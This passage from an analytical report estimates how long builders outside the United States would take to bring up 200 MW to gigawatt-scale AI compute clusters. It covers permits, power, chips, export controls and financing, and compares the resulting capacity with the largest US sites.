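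| October 2023 | 16 | Contract with the suppliers Eviden and ParTec |
| June 2025 | 36 | First entry in the world supercomputer ranking |
| September 2025 | 39 | Official opening |
| November 2025 | 41 | Full exascale speed, 10¹⁸ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic |

Procurement took 16 of the 39 months before the opening, although the machine needed less than 20 MW and the research center already had a suitable site. The remaining 23 months were not especially long for a new kind of machine, and the builders saved time by housing it in prefabricated modules. A smaller section with European-designed processors was still missing at the end of 2025.

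The gigafactories have had a slower start than JUPITER, with 24 months between their announcement and the last deadline for bids. Their builders must install at least as many chips as JUPITER has, and up to twice as many at the larger sites, within 18 months of signing. If they take 23 months, as JUPITER did, the smaller sites will open around mid-2029.

### Attempts to speed up permits

Governments have tried to speed up permits mainly by choosing sites in advance and giving national authorities more say. In February 2025, the French government named 35 sites it considered ready for data centers. Britain has set up AI Growth Zones, where it promises faster planning decisions and better access to power. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to simplify permits, but the European Parliament and member states still have to agree on it.

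There is little evidence of results, and most of it comes from Britain. At Loughton, political support may have helped Nscale get planning permission over local objections, but it didn't bring the opening forward because the grid connection was late. At Iver, west of London, the local council twice refused a large data center before the government approved it. The government then conceded a legal challenge over environmental assessment, and the court was likely to cancel the permission, according to Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*. A developer can therefore still risk losing its permission in court after the government overrules a council.

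The engineering consultancy Hoare Lea found an average delay of 490 days across 33 disputed British planning applications (Alsop (2026), *Inadequate community engagement is slowing down data centre planning permission*). xAI took slightly less time to get Colossus 2 from land clearing to a million H100 equivalents. The sample contains only disputed applications, so the typical delay is shorter. Many of the objections concerned poor consultation, unclear local benefits and energy use, some of which a developer can address before applying. Local politicians can still refuse a project despite national policy. Edinburgh refused a proposed "green data centre" in February 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Data centres*).

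Portugal's treatment of Sines may be a better model. The government gave the project national-interest status ten months before land clearing, and none of the known causes of its later delays was a permit dispute. But Sines also had industrial land and an existing power site, so it is unclear how much the status itself helped.

### Where European projects move quickly

European projects can move quickly when a building, a power supply and a paying customer are already in place. At Sines, the installation of 32,000 H100 equivalents was complete less than six months after the Microsoft deal was announced. This was slower than at Colossus, where xAI had 25,000 H100s running in its first hall 109 days after the first visible work.

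Nscale also went from 25,000 working chips across all its sites at the end of August 2026 to 50,000 by mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). It has contracts for 461,000. Not all of its sites are in Europe, and the new chips may have gone into buildings that other companies had finished earlier. Nscale also owns a maker of prefabricated data center modules, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

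These fast installations depend on a few American customers. Microsoft rents the capacity at Sines and Narvik and had been due to rent Loughton. Microsoft and Anthropic together account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's contracts. A large tenant makes it easier to borrow for construction, but a developer that relies on a single tenant can lose most of a project's income if that tenant leaves.

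The projects that were built quickly are small. Nscale's five operating sites had a combined capacity of 55 MW in August, and the first building at Sines has 33 MW of IT power. A gigawatt would require about 30 buildings of that size. A European developer that wants a frontier-scale cluster therefore has to build new halls. Even with land and power secured, the next 200 MW at Sines will probably take 18 to 24 months.

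## How long a cluster started now would take

If a builder outside the United States commits in December 2026 to a gigawatt cluster on empty land, and already has an offer of a grid connection, it would probably finish around November 2029. A 200 MW site in an existing building could open in early 2028. A gigawatt site that has to wait for a new power plant would more likely open in 2031. The largest American site will have grown by then, and its growth rate will affect the builder's relative position more than saving a few months on construction would.

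### Three cases

The smallest case is 200 MW of IT power in a converted building that runs on rented turbines. A 100 MW site would need half the equipment but take almost as long. In the second case, the grid operator has offered a gigawatt connection, but the builder still needs transformers and a substation. In the third, the builder has no grid offer and cannot rent temporary power, so it has to order a new power plant.

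The total is the longest of the lead times for chips, power and data halls, plus the time to install and test the last racks. Each table cell gives fast, middle and slow estimates in months.

| Step | 200 MW, existing building | 1 GW, grid offer in hand | 1 GW, new power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips delivered | 6 / 12 / 18 | 12 / 24 / 30 | 12 / 24 / 30 |
| Power ready | 6 / 9 / 18 | 18 / 30 / 42 | 24 / 45 / 72 |
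| Permits obtained and halls ready | 6 / 8 / 12 | 21 / 30 / 42 | 21 / 30 / 42 |
| Last racks and commissioning | 2 / 3 / 6 | 3 / 5 / 6 | 3 / 5 / 6 |
| **Total** | **8 / 15 / 24** | **24 / 35 / 48** | **27 / 50 / 78** |
| Full operation | Aug 2027 / Mar 2028 / Dec 2028 | Dec 2028 / Nov 2029 / Dec 2030 | Mar 2029 / Feb 2031 / Jun 2033 |

The fast totals assume every step goes well and the slow ones allow for trouble at every step, so most projects should fall in between. For the new power plant, the fast estimate assumes small turbines and engines. The middle estimate assumes a large turbine that arrives in three years and takes another nine months to install. The slow estimate assumes a five-year queue and a year to build a combined-cycle plant.

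American projects support the middle estimates. Stargate Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to full size, which would be 35 with six months added for permits. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* covers an Iowa campus, possibly for Meta, where land clearing began in January 2025. Epoch expects the campus to reach 1,133 MW in November 2027, 34 months after clearing began, so 35 months from the decision may be slightly optimistic.

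At Meta's largest campus, finished buildings may be without power for more than two years. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, land clearing in Louisiana began in December 2024 and three buildings were complete by September 2026. The utility expects the first two gas plants, with a combined 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028, 48 months after land clearing began. A builder that orders large turbines now joins a longer queue than Meta's utility did.

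A million H100-equivalents (H100e) should be running some months before the full gigawatt, because with Nvidia's Rubin chips, at about 2,210 H100e per megawatt, they would need only about 450 MW. Abilene opened its fourth building five months before its eighth. On a similar schedule, the site with a grid offer would reach a million H100e after about 30 months.

### Which step sets the date in each region

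| Builder | Chips (months) | Power (months) | Halls (months) | Step that sets the date | Time to a million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, approved buyer | 12–24 | 24–36 | 18–24 | Building the substation and halls | 2–3½ years |
| China, Huawei chips | 54, with a quarter of Huawei's output | 12–24 | 18–24 | Chips | About 5 years |
| Nordic countries | 12–24 | 24–48 | 24–36 | Grid connection | 2½–4½ years |
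| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam or Dublin | 12–24 | 84–120 | 24–36 | Grid connection | 7–10 years |

In the Gulf, the lead time depends mainly on construction. At a new site the substation would probably take longest, but a government could supply power until it is ready with turbines that its utilities have already ordered. At the existing Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, the data halls take longer than the power supply. A Saudi builder must also allow about six months for a US export licence.

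A Chinese builder could have power and data halls in about two years but would still be collecting chips. Memory limits Huawei's output now, and Epoch AI expects the weakness of each chip to matter more by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times Huawei's in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

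Smaller Chinese sites have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that Envision's new facility in Ulanqab began operating with 118 MW and 48,000 H100e. With GB300s, the same power would support about 149,000 H100e.

If a European builder does not already have a grid connection, the wait for one determines when the cluster will be ready. If it does, the most likely causes of delay are planning consent and the search for a large tenant.

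### The moving target

Colossus 2 had about 1.475 million H100e in late November 2026. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site after *t* months will have

1.475 million × 2^(*t*/7)

That is an increase of almost elevenfold in 24 months, to about 16 million H100e.

The sites now under construction imply much slower growth. In June, Epoch AI expected the record to return to its trend around the start of 2028, when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would open. It has since cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100e. It now expects Hyperion to have 2.8 million at the end of 2028, a year later and with about a quarter less capacity than it projected in June.

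| Date | Largest projected site | H100e (millions) | Seven-month trend (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| November 2027 | Cedar Rapids | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| December 2029 | Hyperion | 5.2 | 57 |

The foreign builder's share is its capacity divided by the capacity of the largest site on the day the builder's site opens. The 200 MW site uses GB300s and has a capacity of 253,000 H100e. Each gigawatt site uses Rubins and has a capacity of 2.21 million H100e, although a site that opens in 2031 would probably get better chips. The first percentage in each cell is for the middle estimate of the opening date, and the second is for the fast estimate.

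| Case | Record doubles every seven months | Only sites now under construction | Record stays at 1.475 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW, existing building | 4% / 8% | 11% / 14% | 17% / 17% |
| 1 GW, grid offer in hand | 5% / 14% | 49% / 49% | 150% / 150% |
| 1 GW, new power plant | 1% / 10% | 42% / 49% | 150% / 150% |

Neither of the first two assumptions is a good forecast for late 2029. If the seven-month trend continued, the largest site would have 47 million H100e by then. Even with Rubins, it would need 21 GW, about as much as Epoch expects all AI data centers in the United States to need in late 2027. But counting only today's construction sites leaves out those that American companies will start in 2027 and 2028, some of which will be open by late 2029.

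Based on the projected sites, the size of the world's largest cluster would double about every eleven months between now and May 2028. If that pace continued, the gigawatt site with a grid offer would open at a third of the size of the largest cluster at that time in the fast case, and a sixth in the middle case. These shares are more plausible than 5% or 49%. In both cases, the new site would be larger than any cluster in the world today.

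Much depends on Fairwater Wisconsin, where Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft will finish nine buildings within two years of levelling the ground. Microsoft has already redesigned the site once. If Fairwater were not finished by the end of 2028, Hyperion would probably then be the largest of the sites now under construction, and a foreign gigawatt site that opened at that time would have more than three-quarters of Hyperion's capacity.

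### If the leading US labs slowed down

An American slowdown could shorten lead times abroad by freeing equipment. The think tank IFP pointed out in 2024 that data centers everywhere depend on the same scarce memory and chip packaging, so lower American demand should help other buyers. The Cedar Rapids site alone is due to receive about 202,000 B300s and 197,000 Rubins. If its owner cancelled it, those chips would cover most of a foreign gigawatt site, which would need about 250,000 Rubins. A slowdown would also make it easier to hire the engineers who commission liquid-cooled halls.

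The amount freed could be small, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing goes to other uses. It puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100e, less than a month of Nvidia's expected 2026 output. If OpenAI or Anthropic ordered less, their cloud suppliers could use the chips for other customers. A lab could also stop training larger models and still need all its chips to serve its users.

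Earlier chip deliveries would speed up some sites but not others. If all the chips for the gigawatt site with a grid offer arrived in 12 months instead of 24, the middle estimate would still be 35 months, because the halls and the substation take longer. The 200 MW site would open three months sooner with earlier chips. A freed turbine slot could save the most time, if the turbine suits the local grid frequency. Getting power in 30 months instead of 45 would shorten the third case from 50 months to 35.

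The opposite argument is that Washington would tighten exports to stop others from catching up. IFP wants the most powerful models trained in the United States, partly because the government would have less oversight of models trained abroad. IFP used this concern to argue for building faster at home, but it could also justify export limits if American companies built less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers. Those chips would provide about twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Officials would probably worry more about such exports if Colossus 2 had stopped growing.

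The effect of tighter rules would depend on their form. An allowance of 100,000 chips a year would let the builder get 250,000 Rubins in 30 months, about when the substation and halls are ready, so it would add little to the middle estimate. A single licence for 35,000 chips, like G42's first one, would cover only 14% of the site's chips. A ban would stop the project unless the builder already had its chips or could use Chinese ones.

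Tighter export rules are the greater risk to a foreign builder's schedule. The US government can change a rule within weeks, while a cancelled American order helps the builder only when the factory reaches that order's place in the queue, and other American companies may claim the place first. The builder would gain much more if the record stopped rising, which would raise its share of the record from 5% or 49% to 150%. That would require American companies to stop expanding their largest sites. If they paused only training, Cedar Rapids, Hyperion and Fairwater would still be on course to open.

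### Ways to shorten the wait

The most effective way to save time is to take over a site that someone else has started. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that such a site already comes with a power connection, permits, equipment and a construction team. Anthropic is using five sites from different developers, each between 168 and 430 MW, so that work can proceed on all five at once.

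If a buyer finds a gigawatt site where the halls and the substation each need 15 more months, the chips take longest, and the total falls from 35 months to 29. If the seller's chip order comes with the site, the total falls to 20 months. Tenants do give up large sites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft took it over. Outside the United States, most known sites for sale or lease are much smaller. A foreign company that rents in Texas gets computing power but not a cluster in its own country.

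Taking over another buyer's turbine or transformer order helps only if the equipment suits the site. If the manufacturer has not started building the equipment, the new buyer may be able to switch the order to another model.

A government can shorten the waits for permits and the grid connection by giving the project priority. If permits took one month instead of six and the connection took 18 months instead of 30, the total would fall from 35 months to 30, and the halls would become the slowest part. The government can also guarantee loans or buy computing time, which may let the builder order equipment sooner.

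An operator that accepts lower reliability needs less equipment. Without the seven spares in the earlier 35 MW turbine example, the gas plant could supply on average about 1,160 of the 1,200 MW that a gigawatt site needs, a shortfall of about 3%. The operator could slow some of the chips when power falls short. The real loss might be smaller, because data centers typically use only 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. Skipping tests is riskier, because a cooling fault can destroy the racks.

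### Cost and financing

A gigawatt cluster costs about $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* gives $38.1 billion for Google's 1,006 MW site in Texas. Epoch AI (2025) gives $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which is $35–41 billion per gigawatt of IT power. *The Information* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost at up to $50 billion. A gas plant large enough for the site might cost another $3.5 billion, according to an Epoch estimate cited in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*.

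Analysts disagree about whether money is the main limit. The Information argues that capital is now scarcer than computing power, in an article introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Epoch thinks financing is unlikely to hold back the leading labs soon. It cites Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced $50 billion of infrastructure. Investors have since committed nearly that much in debt.

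Anthropic's financing suggests how both could be right. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, to be paid out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest and the unprotected part pays 8.5%. That difference would be about $1 billion a year on $38 billion, though it overstates the value of Broadcom's promise because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

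A foreign builder therefore needs a strong guarantor or a tenant that lenders trust. State funds in the Gulf can provide the money or the guarantee, and the Chinese government could do the same for a favoured company. Europe's private developers depend on tenants such as Microsoft.

Lenders care about the contract because the money takes years to earn back. Galileo Research (2026), an investor memo, puts Microsoft's annualised revenue at $6.2 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity. At that rate, $38 billion would take about six years to recover, before running costs and interest. The revenue figure covers all of Microsoft's data centers, so an AI site could earn more, but its chips may be outdated within six years.

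Competition for loans may also grow. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by five of the largest US technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies will have to borrow more or draw on savings, and lenders may prefer them to a new foreign company.

### How much each assumption matters

Financing comes before most orders, so a delay in financing moves everything else back. The changes below are relative to the 35-month estimate for a gigawatt site with a grid offer.

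| Change | New total (months) |
|---|---|
| Chips in 12 months instead of 24 | 35 |
| Chips in 36 months | 41 |
| Grid connection in 18 months instead of 30 | 35 |
| Grid connection in 42 months | 47 |
| Halls in 21 months instead of 30 | 35 |
| Halls in 42 months | 47 |
| Grid connection in 18 months and halls in 21 | 29 |
| The same, with chips in 12 months | 26 |
| Last racks and commissioning in 8 months instead of 5 | 38 |
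| Six months to raise the money before any order | 41 |

A new cluster's opening date is more certain than how close it will come to the record by then. In Epoch's simulations, the record's past growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. If growth continues at those rates, a gigawatt site that opens after 24 months would reach 28% of the record at the slower rate and 6% at the faster one.

The choice of chip matters almost as much as the pace of growth. With GB300s instead of Rubins, the same gigawatt would provide 1.27 million H100e, and its compute would fall from 49% to 28% of that of the largest site now under construction. Projections for the American sites can also change sharply. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Hyperion at 1,632 MW in 2028, but three weeks later Epoch expected only 1,117 MW by the end of 2028.
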